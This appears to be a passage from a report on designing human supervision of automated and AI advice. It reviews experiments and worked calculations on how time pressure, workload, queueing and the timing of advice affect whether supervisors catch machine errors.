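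The countdown seemed to make the overturned judgements worse. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points for experts with the countdown and 19.4 points for experts without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, which varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it outright), average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference.

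Experts can give advice more weight without changing sides more often. For example, an expert who would say 45 per cent alone might see an incorrect AI estimate of 15 per cent. If the expert moves 0.48 of the way towards the AI's estimate, the answer will be about 31 per cent, and if the expert moves 0.54 of the way, it will be about 29. Both answers are above the 25 per cent threshold, so a count of overturned judgements would be the same in either case.

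The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start, so it isn't the share of wrong advice that experts accepted. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same answer.

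Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had used the same task, also with 28 experts, to study cases where the expert and the AI make similar mistakes. Experts were more likely to follow the AI when its estimate was close to their own wrong one. Time pressure weakened this tendency, although it made experts rely on the AI more overall. Perhaps the hurried experts used the advice with less attention to whether it matched their own estimate.

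Haduong and Smith's participants had a harder time, partly because their AI was much worse. They judged each hotel review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer. Unaided people do little better than chance at this task, and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Its advice therefore contained no information, and relying on it more couldn't help. Under the 30-second limit, participants were more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. One wrote that in the timed cases they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". Participants' accuracy also fell slightly under the limit.

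In one condition of the same experiment, participants lost money for each wrong answer. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra time improves a decision only if the person knows what to look for.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) found that people used automated advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25, and that a more transparent display didn't make up for the lost time. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian military cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack, sometimes with advice from an AI. The researchers reported no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly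 less responsible for their decisions with 4 seconds, and less responsible with the AI than without it. The researchers didn't analyse whether participants caught bad advice, so the study doesn't show that the shorter limit was harmless for supervision.

### Final errors and missed errors

A small calculation shows how hurry can improve results in one experiment and worsen them in another. Suppose a machine's proposals are wrong 5 per cent of the time. A supervisor who checks them catches and corrects 80 per cent of the wrong proposals, but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones, and each false rejection produces an error.

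Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong. A supervisor who checks everything catches 40 of these and misses 10, but also introduces errors into 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves 57.5 errors, more than the 50 that would result from accepting everything unread.

| Proposals checked | Missed machine errors per 1,000 | False rejections per 1,000 | Final errors | Detection rate | Cost if a missed error counts ten times as much |
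|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 47.5 | 5.75% | 80% | 147.5 |
| Half, at random | 30 | 23.75 | 5.4% | 40% | 323.75 |
| None | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 500 |

Suppose time pressure makes this supervisor skip checks. Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when person and machine work together, then rises slightly, from 94.25 to 95 per cent, but the detection rate falls from 80 per cent to zero. Two experimenters could therefore measure this supervisor accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether time pressure helped, if one measured joint accuracy and the other measured detection.

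The result also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If it is wrong 25 per cent of the time, checking everything leaves 8.75 per cent final errors and checking nothing leaves 25 per cent. With the figures for checking used here, checks cause more errors than they prevent once the machine's error rate falls below about 5.9 per cent. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern in 2009, when time pressure helped people with a reliable aid and hurt people with an unreliable one.

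However, this treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed machine error is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the ranking reverses and checking everything becomes by far the best option, as the last column of the table shows. Even a factor of about 1.2 is enough to make checking everything worthwhile, because checking all 1,000 proposals prevents 40 machine errors and causes 47.5 false rejections. Most organisations that appoint a supervisor do so because a missed error could kill someone or lose a lot of money, whereas a false rejection often means only a delay. And if the supervisor can usually do the job correctly by hand after rejecting a good proposal, many false rejections won't lead to an error. If only half of them do, checking everything leaves 3.4 per cent final errors, which is fewer than not checking leaves.

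Hurried supervisors may keep checking everything but do it badly, instead of skipping checks. If haste cuts the share of errors caught to 60 per cent and doubles false rejections to 10 per cent, the final error rate rises to 11.5 per cent, about twice the rate with proper checks or with none. Rieger and colleagues' luggage screeners were closer to this case. They still looked for themselves, but searched faster and made more mistakes.

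When there isn't time to check every proposal properly, it may be better to check fewer and choose them well. Suppose the designer can sort the proposals so that the riskier half contains 90 per cent of the machine's errors, and the supervisor checks only that half. The detection rate is then 72 per cent, and only 3.7 per cent of final decisions are wrong. With missed errors counting tenfold, the weighted total of wrong decisions is about 163, not much more than the 147.5 for checking everything, and the supervisor does half the work. But someone has to know in advance which proposals are risky. If the sorting relies on the machine's own confidence ratings, and some serious errors are rated as high-confidence, nobody will check them.

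### How advice enters a decision

The calculation assumes that a supervisor either checks a proposal or doesn't, but people often take in the evidence and the advice together. Psychologists describe such decisions with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer over time and responds when the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers slower and more accurate, and these models usually represent hurrying as a lower threshold.

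Strickland and colleagues used a model of this kind to study how advice affects decisions. In a simulated air traffic control task, participants had to detect aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. They worked either without an aid or with one that was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The more reliable aid had larger effects, and people trusted it more.

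People might use an aid as what the researchers call an advisor, letting its advice change how they treat the evidence on the display but still deciding from that evidence. Or they might count the advice itself as evidence, so that it pushes them towards the recommended answer whatever the display shows. The researchers fitted their model to people's choices and response times and found that participants mostly used the less reliable aid as an advisor, but counted the more reliable aid's advice as evidence. This direct influence tended to be stronger in people who trusted the aid more.

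In a made-up example, a supervisor answers once the evidence leans 10 units in either direction. The display supplies about one unit a second in favour of the truth, and the machine's advice immediately counts for 4 units. Without advice, the supervisor takes about 10 seconds. Correct advice leaves only 6 units to gather, which takes 6 seconds. Wrong advice puts the supervisor 4 units in the wrong direction, so reaching the right answer takes 14 seconds. This would explain why Strickland and colleagues' participants were slow when they correctly went against the aid.

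It also shows how a designer can set too short a time budget. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, this supervisor's decisions take 6.4 seconds on average. A designer who saw that figure might think 10 seconds was generous, but the supervisor would need four more to overrule wrong advice. When a machine is reliable, almost all the recorded times are for acceptances, so the designer can learn very little from them about how long it takes to catch an error. To find out, the designer has to include known errors and time those separately.

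Advice has more influence when the threshold is lower. If haste cuts the threshold from 10 units to 5, wrong advice brings the supervisor within one unit of accepting it, and a single misleading glance at the display can then be enough. Strickland and colleagues studied the aid's reliability, not time pressure, so this is a prediction from the model. It is consistent with the greater weight that hurried pathologists gave to their AI. The same process probably applies to advice from people. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) reports two experiments in which evidence built up at the same rate whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

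### Insurance claims refused in about a second

Sometimes the time spent is enough to show that a check can't have been thorough. In March 2023 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna used a computer system called PXDX to pick out claims in which the test or treatment didn't match a diagnosis that Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed the refusals, often in batches. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 refusals.

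Nobody can even open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if PXDX flagged a claim that Cigna should have paid, the doctor had almost no chance of noticing. We can't tell from this figure how many refusals were wrong, because a simple matching rule might be right nearly every time. But even if it was, the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to its accuracy.

Cigna disputed the report. It said that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, and that the company used it to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

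Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews had been lawful.

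## Setting how much else the supervisor has to do

A time budget for a single check assumes that the supervisor can start as soon as the proposal appears. Most supervisors have other work, so designers also need to know how much of it a person can do before more errors get through, and how long proposals will wait to be checked.

### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this. In it, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a PC. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

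*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults. The display had four gauges, whose pointers normally wandered around the middle of the scale. If a pointer shifted off centre, the routine usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. If the routine missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

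Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the routine caught 14 in every block, for others it caught nine, and for the rest it alternated between the two. Participants with the alternating routine were catching more than 80 per cent of its misses after about 40 minutes. Those with a constant routine caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether their routine missed two malfunctions per block or seven. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, participants who had had a constant routine improved but still did worse than the others.

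The 1993 experiments produced the same gap, which opened after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the errors were visible enough to catch, and the combination of other work and a consistent machine led people to miss them.

Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, but that is debatable. In the early version, they told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also to catch anything the automation missed. Participants who mostly watched the target and the fuel tanks were following the first half of that instruction. Office supervisors get a similar mixed message if their manager counts the cases they finish and only mentions checking in passing.

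Another experiment in the 1992 report reduced people's workload by having the computer handle tracking or fuel. People responded faster to the gauges they were still monitoring themselves, and more accurately, though the accuracy result was borderline. These gains faded with practice, so a test of beginners may overstate how much an extra task will harm experienced supervisors' performance.

The same participants were poor at supervising the task the computer had taken over. The researchers had planted small deviations in it, such as a slow drift of the target, and participants reported between a quarter and half of these deviations, depending on the task. They reported them from memory at the end of a block, so they may have noticed more at the time.

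### More aircraft, more misses

Air traffic controllers provide better evidence about professionals, because researchers can vary their workload by adding aircraft. Controllers have to find conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In the 1990s, US planners were considering "free flight", which would let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft while controllers mostly monitored.

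Galster and colleagues tested a mature form of free flight with ten working controllers, in a study published as a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). The controllers had to say which two aircraft were heading for a conflict, and roughly where, before the two came too close. They missed 10 per cent of conflicts with 11 aircraft in the sector and 50 per cent with 17. Their warnings came an average of 196 seconds ahead in the lighter traffic and 145 seconds ahead in the heavier traffic.

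The difference between 10 and 50 per cent is uncertain because the sample was small. Five controllers worked at each traffic level and each met two aircraft conflicts, so the percentages represent one and five misses out of ten. The controllers also missed most cases where one aircraft changed height or speed to avoid another, 70 per cent in lighter traffic and 85 per cent in heavier. But those were harder to catch, because the controller had to speak before the pilot acted.

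Controllers coped with heavy traffic partly by neglecting the minor task of ticking off each point on an aircraft's route as the aircraft passed it. In runs without aircraft conflicts, they left 5 per cent of these points unticked in the lighter traffic and 32 per cent in the heavier. They still accepted aircraft into the sector as quickly in heavier traffic as in lighter. Designers might therefore use neglected record-keeping as a sign of overload, since it is much easier to count than missed errors.

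Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) then separated the effect of traffic from the effect of the controller's role. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of their experiment, controllers handled equivalent traffic in two roles. In one, they found aircraft conflicts and resolved them by instructing the pilots. In the other, they only clicked a button to report the conflicts they found. They missed 65 per cent of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 per cent in moderate traffic, and their role made no significant difference to these figures.

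But the controllers' role did affect how soon they noticed aircraft conflicts. In heavy traffic, they detected conflicts almost two minutes later when they were only monitoring than when they were in control. In moderate traffic there was no delay. A count of misses alone would not have shown the delay in heavy traffic, which could use up all the time a supervisor has.

### Watching without acting

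Supervisors who only watch may not realise that they are losing track. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had controllers either direct simulated traffic or monitor it, and measured their awareness of the situation by how quickly they answered questions about the traffic. Controllers answered more slowly when monitoring. Heavier traffic slowed their answers much further when they were monitoring, but made no difference when they were directing.

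The controllers rated monitoring as less work than controlling, which was reasonable because they had less to do. But they mistakenly believed that their awareness was just as good when monitoring. Asking supervisors whether they are keeping up is therefore unreliable, particularly if their job is mostly to watch.

A computer could do the watching instead and call the person when it finds a problem. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, tested an extreme version of this with eight retired controllers in a NASA simulation. The radar screen showed no traffic until the computer detected an aircraft conflict. Then all the aircraft appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller had to decide what to do. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 49 per cent of these cases, compared with 59 per cent when they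 had watched the traffic and found the conflict themselves.

That suggests that people need time to understand a situation they haven't been following, but the result is fragile. It combined 20-minute and 60-minute runs. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues), a second analysis, used only the 60-minute runs, and the figures were 51 and 53 per cent. Controllers even responded faster on average when the computer did the detecting (45 seconds) than when they did it themselves (68 seconds), though this difference was not statistically significant.

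The measurements weren't quite comparable either. Controllers who found an aircraft conflict themselves had to press a key to start the timer, and anyone who pressed it late would seem to have responded faster. In the other condition, the sudden display of traffic could be cluttered with overlapping labels, which took time to tidy. The experiment gives a reason to measure how long supervisors need to understand a situation when the computer alerts them, but it can't give a figure for that delay.

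### The same person under a heavier load

Two people doing the same tasks can feel very different amounts of pressure. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students doing a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether each pair would come too close (a conflict). For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself. In both groups it handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve.

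The simulation paused every three minutes so that the students could rate their workload from 1 to 10. For each missed aircraft conflict, the researchers averaged the student's last two ratings before it and compared the result with that student's average for the whole experiment. For every point by which the recent ratings exceeded that average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the conflict.

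In this statistical model, the factor of 1.75 applies to the odds of success, not the success rate. Suppose a student with a normal workload resolves 80 per cent of the missed aircraft conflicts, or four for every one that gets through. A rise of one unit would divide those odds by 1.75, leaving about 2.3 resolved for every one that gets through, or 70 per cent. A rise of two units would bring the rate down to about 57 per cent.

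When the researchers compared students with one another, however, average workload didn't predict how many aircraft conflicts they resolved. Both results can be true. Suppose Ana usually rates her workload as 3, Ben usually rates his as 6, and each resolves four out of five missed aircraft conflicts. Comparing Ana with Ben shows no effect of workload, but each may still do worse than usual when their own rating rises, Ana's to 4 or Ben's to 7.

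People use rating scales differently, so Ben's 6 may mean the same load as Ana's 3. Ben may also be more skilled, or he may rate his load higher because he puts more effort into checking, which would offset some of the harm. Comparing each person with themselves removes stable differences like these. Comparing people with each other is also less precise, because it uses only one average per student, based on just six missed aircraft conflicts.

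Among the students whose automation only highlighted aircraft, however, there was an effect between people. Those with higher average workload did worse, by a factor of 1.21 per unit. The effect within each person was also stronger in this group, at 2.02, compared with 1.51 in the group whose automation acted by itself.

Workload may not account for all of the 1.75 figure. Everyone faced the same six missed aircraft conflicts, so if the difficult ones happened to follow busy periods, difficulty would explain some of the apparent effect of workload. Workload also tended to rise with fatigue, which predicted misses in a separate analysis. An earlier experiment with 102 students, by some of the same researchers, found no effect of workload.

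Even so, the result suggests that managers watching for overload should compare each supervisor's workload with that person's usual level, since the supervisor with the highest rating may simply give high ratings. The missed aircraft conflicts came about three minutes after the nearest rating, on average, so a rise might give enough warning to hand some work to a colleague. Few workplaces could interrupt supervisors every three minutes to ask for a rating, though, so managers may have to count open tasks instead.

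### Too little to do

Some evidence suggests that a supervisor can have too little other work. In *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, Edwards, Homola and colleagues gave eight retired controllers an hour of simulated traffic about 20 per cent above the sector's normal maximum of 18 aircraft. In one condition the controllers only had to detect aircraft conflicts. In others they also handled routine tasks, decisions about requests from pilots and neighbouring sectors, or both.

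The controllers were slowest when detection was their only task. They took 340 seconds on average from the moment both aircraft were visible, compared with 282 seconds when they also did the routine work of accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them on. In the detection-only condition, they also rated their workload lowest and were slow to answer questions about the traffic. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the controllers were bored and had become less engaged.

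Adding work didn't always help, however. Controllers were significantly slower when they handled requests, with or without the routine tasks, than when they did the routine tasks alone. The kind of work may explain this. A controller has to look at an aircraft when accepting it and again when handing it on, which refreshes their picture of the traffic, while a pilot's request concentrates attention on one aircraft.

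Edwards and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation for the slow detections. Controllers with time to spare sometimes let a situation develop, because many apparent aircraft conflicts turn out to need no action. The controllers in this study may have seen the conflicts early and chosen to report them later. The study measured when they reported a conflict, so it can't show whether they were deliberately waiting or hadn't noticed it sooner.

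The gauge-watching experiment seems to contradict the boredom explanation, since people with nothing else to do caught errors very efficiently. But its sessions lasted only half an hour, and in the early version the routine missed something at least twice every ten minutes. Neither experiment tested the much duller job of a supervisor who sees one serious error a month, where boredom seems most likely to matter. Griffiths and colleagues also looked for signs of boredom among students whose automation did nearly all the work, and found that extra workload made them worse at catching its misses.

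A review of 34 studies of air traffic controllers' vigilance, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), concludes that controllers disengage when they have too little to do and work less precisely when they have too much. The review also finds that current monitoring systems, which use signals such as brain activity and eye movements, can't reliably tell underload from overload. This is a serious limitation for anyone using them to decide whether a supervisor needs more work or less.

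Researchers have also tried to keep controllers engaged. Aich and colleagues mention that building small challenges into a task can improve vigilance. In one simulator study in their review, with 14 participants, a vigilance score based on brain activity rose from 0.42 to 0.51. But the study reported no operational measures, and a higher score doesn't show that anyone caught more errors.

The NASA experiment unintentionally included regular prompts to look at the traffic. Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload and then answered a question meant to measure their awareness, such as whether more than three aircraft would leave the sector in the next minute. Without these questions, the controllers who only had to detect might have been even slower. Every condition included the questions, so the results can't show whether they helped.

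A designer who wants to use prompts should compare how many errors one group of supervisors catches with them and another group catches without them. A useful prompt would send the supervisor back to the material where errors appear. A button that supervisors press only to confirm they are awake may show that someone is present, but they can press it without looking at a single proposal.

### How long proposals wait

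Even a supervisor who stays alert can check only one proposal at a time. If proposals arrive at random, some will arrive while the supervisor is still checking an earlier one and will have to wait, even if the supervisor has enough time on average to check them all.

Suppose one supervisor checks proposals in the order they arrive, taking an average of 60 seconds on each. The proposals might be drug doses, insurance claims or requests for approval from an AI agent. If 40 arrive in an hour, the supervisor is busy 67 per cent of the time, but the average proposal still waits 2 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. At 50 an hour, the supervisor is busy 83 per cent of the time and the average wait is 5 minutes.

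| Proposals per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Share waiting over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 0.5 minutes | 9% |
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute | 18% |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 34% |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 60% |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes | 78% |

These figures come from the simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. If *a* proposals arrive per minute and the supervisor can check *c* per minute, the share of time that the supervisor is busy, known as utilisation, is *u* = *a*/*c*. The average wait is *u*/(*c* − *a*) minutes, and the share of proposals that wait longer than *t* minutes is *u* × e^(−(*c* − *a*)*t*). At 40 proposals an hour, *a* is two thirds and *c* is 1, so the average wait is two thirds divided by one third, or 2 minutes.

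As *a* approaches *c*, the wait grows without limit, so going from 40 to 50 proposals an hour adds three minutes to the average wait, while going from 20 to 30 adds only half a minute. Other work also lengthens the wait. If a supervisor with 40 proposals an hour must also answer ten telephone calls, which arrive at random and take a minute each on average, there are 50 jobs an hour and the average wait is 5 minutes.

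The model assumes that proposals arrive independently, that the supervisor never takes a break, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are very long. With an average of 60 seconds, about 5 per cent of checks would take more than three minutes. If every check took exactly 60 seconds, the average waits would be half as long, at 1 minute for 40 proposals an hour and 2.5 minutes for 50. Waits would be longer than in the table if proposals arrived in bursts, as they might when a single fault affects several machines.

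The model's most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor works at the same pace however long the queue gets. People hurry when the queue grows, so it stays shorter than the model predicts, but their checks get worse, as the luggage screeners' did. Designers should therefore record both how long proposals wait and how long checks take as the queue grows.

A timed veto makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose each proposal takes effect after two minutes unless the supervisor has opened it, and the supervisor skips any that have already taken effect. Skipping them shortens the queue, so fewer proposals wait too long than the table shows. Even so, about 15 per cent would take effect unseen at 40 proposals an hour, and about 20 per cent at 50. Checking more carefully wouldn't help with these proposals, and if it made the checks longer, even more would take effect unseen.

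Human factors engineers often use a utilisation of about 70 per cent as a rough upper limit for people who supervise machines. By that rule, 40 proposals an hour is just acceptable and 50 is too many. The rule helps identify obviously overloaded jobs, but it doesn't account for how soon each proposal needs an answer. At 40 an hour, utilisation is 67 per cent and a third of the proposals wait more than two minutes. That might be fine for insurance claims, but not for a machine that acts after 90 seconds. If no more than one proposal in ten may wait over two minutes, the supervisor can handle only about 21 an hour, or 35 per cent utilisation.

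Adding a second supervisor helps most if the two share a queue. If each had a separate queue of 40 proposals an hour, proposals would wait 2 minutes on average. If both took the next proposal from a single queue of 80 an hour, the average wait would fall to 48 seconds, and the proportion waiting over two minutes would fall from 34 to 14 per cent. Each supervisor would still be busy 67 per cent of the time. Waits are shorter because neither supervisor is idle while proposals queue for the other, but both need to understand every kind of proposal.

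Managers should be wary of filling the third of the hour when a supervisor seems to be idle. In the queueing example, that idle time keeps the wait down to two minutes. Bert Ruitenberg of the international federation of controllers' associations also argued, in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, that when automation saves a person one kind of work, they can't necessarily take on an equal amount of another. A supervisor who needs something to do in the gaps should have work they can drop the moment a proposal arrives, such as reviewing earlier decisions of the same kind.

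## Choosing when the proposal appears and whether it waits for consent

The designer has to decide whether the machine shows its answer as soon as the supervisor gets to a case or only after the supervisor has made a judgement. The designer also has to decide whether the machine waits as long as necessary for the supervisor to respond, acts after a delay, or acts straight away.

### Advice before or after the supervisor looks

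Rieger and Manzey studied the timing of advice in their two 2020 luggage-screening experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each simulated X-ray image. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of either high or low reliability. The aid's advice appeared before the inspection in one experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the other.

In the experiment where the advice came first, people did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, with or without an aid. In the one where it came afterwards, time pressure harmed only the people who worked alone. So an aid could offset the time pressure, but only if people had first looked on their own. Even then, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either experiment.

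The two orders were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is indirect. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people who read that a bag is clear before searching it have less reason to look in every corner, and with 4.5 seconds may not bother. If the advice comes after they have searched, they can use it to settle a doubtful case.

Early suggestions can also narrow the search for a plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots replan flights around bad weather. Some pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the consequences. Others used a version that suggested a route by itself. When the suggested route was poor, pilots who saw it early tended to explore less and were more likely to accept it.

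### When the early answer is wrong

A randomised trial shows how much the order can matter. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom cases and asked them to choose a plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong but sounded professional. One treated a student who rarely spoke in class as disengaged, although the student took notes and finished the work.

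When the advice was wrong, trainees who had recorded their own answer first got 53.5 per cent of cases right, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. They also copied the wrong recommendation in full much less often (26 per cent of cases, against 47). When the advice was correct, the two groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trainees who saw wrong advice first did worse than a third group that had no AI, while those who answered first did about as well as that group.

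An AI that is wrong half the time is unusual, and the benefit would be much harder to see in joint accuracy if the AI were better. If the same rates held with an AI that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, both groups would get about 65 per cent of cases right, even though one group would still catch a larger share of the AI's errors.

Yan didn't vary time pressure, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) did. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. To create time pressure, the researchers showed participants a 60-second countdown for each alien, though they could continue after it ran out.

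In an experiment with 316 people, some saw the AI's answer before giving their own and others saw it afterward. The order made no significant difference when there was no countdown. With a countdown, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster than those who answered first, but they also accepted more of its wrong and second-best answers. The two groups' overall scores were similar.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, participants under time pressure who saw the AI's answer first spent 39 seconds on each alien and accepted 56 per cent of the AI's faulty answers. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's spent 56 seconds and accepted 42 per cent. Someone working without a break could treat about 92 aliens an hour at the faster pace and 64 at the slower one. If a supervisor is already busy most of the time, the extra 17 seconds per case could create a long queue.

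In the same experiment, people who had worked with the countdown stayed fast after the researchers removed it, so hurrying supervisors only occasionally may also affect their unhurried work. Participants who accepted many faulty answers in the first half usually did so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing down the people who need it by giving them advice after they have made their own judgement, which would take less time than slowing everybody.

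### Trials with doctors

Two trials with doctors reached different conclusions. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the patient's information, and worst with no advice. Those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

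Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult an AI either before or after forming their own assessment of difficult cases. Those who consulted it first averaged 85 per cent and the others 82 per cent, which wasn't a significant difference. Those who consulted it first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points, on the part covering the final diagnosis and next steps.

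Two features of the trial call for caution in applying this result to supervision. First, the AI scored at least as well by itself as doctors did with it, so the trial is better evidence about using good advice than about catching bad advice. Second, doctors who assessed the case before seeing the AI's opinion pasted their answers into the AI along with the patient's details. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. If the AI's opinion partly repeated the doctor's, it was less useful as a second opinion. A designer who wants independent judgements should therefore also withhold the supervisor's answer from the machine.

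Experts who see a machine's answer first don't always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed breast images after seeing a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The study didn't test having them read the images first, so it can't show whether that would have been better still.

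### The cost of judging first

People who commit to an answer tend to keep it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of faked videos. People who disagreed with an AI kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right.

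Berger and colleagues propose avoiding this stubbornness by having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. On average, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than having one person decide with AI advice.

However, the method was worse at catching the AI's errors. Final accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than with one advised person when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points higher when the AI was right. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so out of 100 decisions the method would avoid about eight false rejections but let through nearly three more machine errors. If letting an error through is more than about three times as bad as a false rejection, the method does more harm than good. It also needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases,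 depending on the dataset, and a busy workplace may not have one free.

An independent judgement is also worth less if the supervisor has hardly any time to make it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants viewed pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants said whether both showed the same person, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

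Advice raised accuracy from about 63 to 78 per cent when people had two seconds to look, and from about 68 to 80 per cent when they had ten. Advice therefore cut the accuracy lost to having less time by more than half, from about 5 percentage points to 2, although people still did much worse than the system alone.

When the system was wrong, it led people to abandon many correct answers. Accuracy in these cases fell by 44 per cent of its original level under the two-second limit and by 31 per cent under the ten-second limit. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the difference between the two limits could be due to chance.

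People also seemed to have trouble telling good advice from bad. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer in 30 per cent of cases where it was right and 33 per cent where it was wrong. When they were certain, they switched in about 7 per cent of cases either way. The photographs were no longer visible by then, so people couldn't look again to check which answer was right. A supervisor who disagrees with a machine should be able to go back to the evidence, and the time budget should include time for this.

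When a full independent judgement would take far too long, as with a proposed flight route containing dozens of points, the supervisor can still make a short prediction before seeing the proposal. At Cali, for example, before loading the new point, a pilot could have said which way the aircraft should turn. The line running east-northeast on the map would then have contradicted that prediction. Nobody has tested this remedy in that cockpit, but it would take only a few seconds and would not require knowing the right code for the beacon.

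### What happens if the supervisor says nothing

The designer has to decide what the machine does if the supervisor doesn't respond to a proposal. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce a ten-step scale of machine independence, based on Sheridan's work, that includes three options. With consent, the fifth step, the machine waits for approval. With a timed veto, the sixth, it acts unless the supervisor stops it within a set time. With exception, the seventh, it acts and then informs the supervisor.

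Suppose a hospital computer controls a patient's insulin pump while a nurse supervises. Somebody has taken a blood sample from an arm with a glucose drip in it, so the sugar reading is far too high. The computer proposes doubling the insulin from 2 units an hour to 4, which could make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The nurse could catch the error by checking where the sample came from.

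| What the nurse does | Consent | Two-minute veto | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because another patient needs help | The dose stays at 2 | The dose doubles after two minutes | The dose doubles at once |
| Looks, but misses the error | The dose doubles when the nurse approves | The dose doubles after two minutes | The dose has already doubled and stays there |
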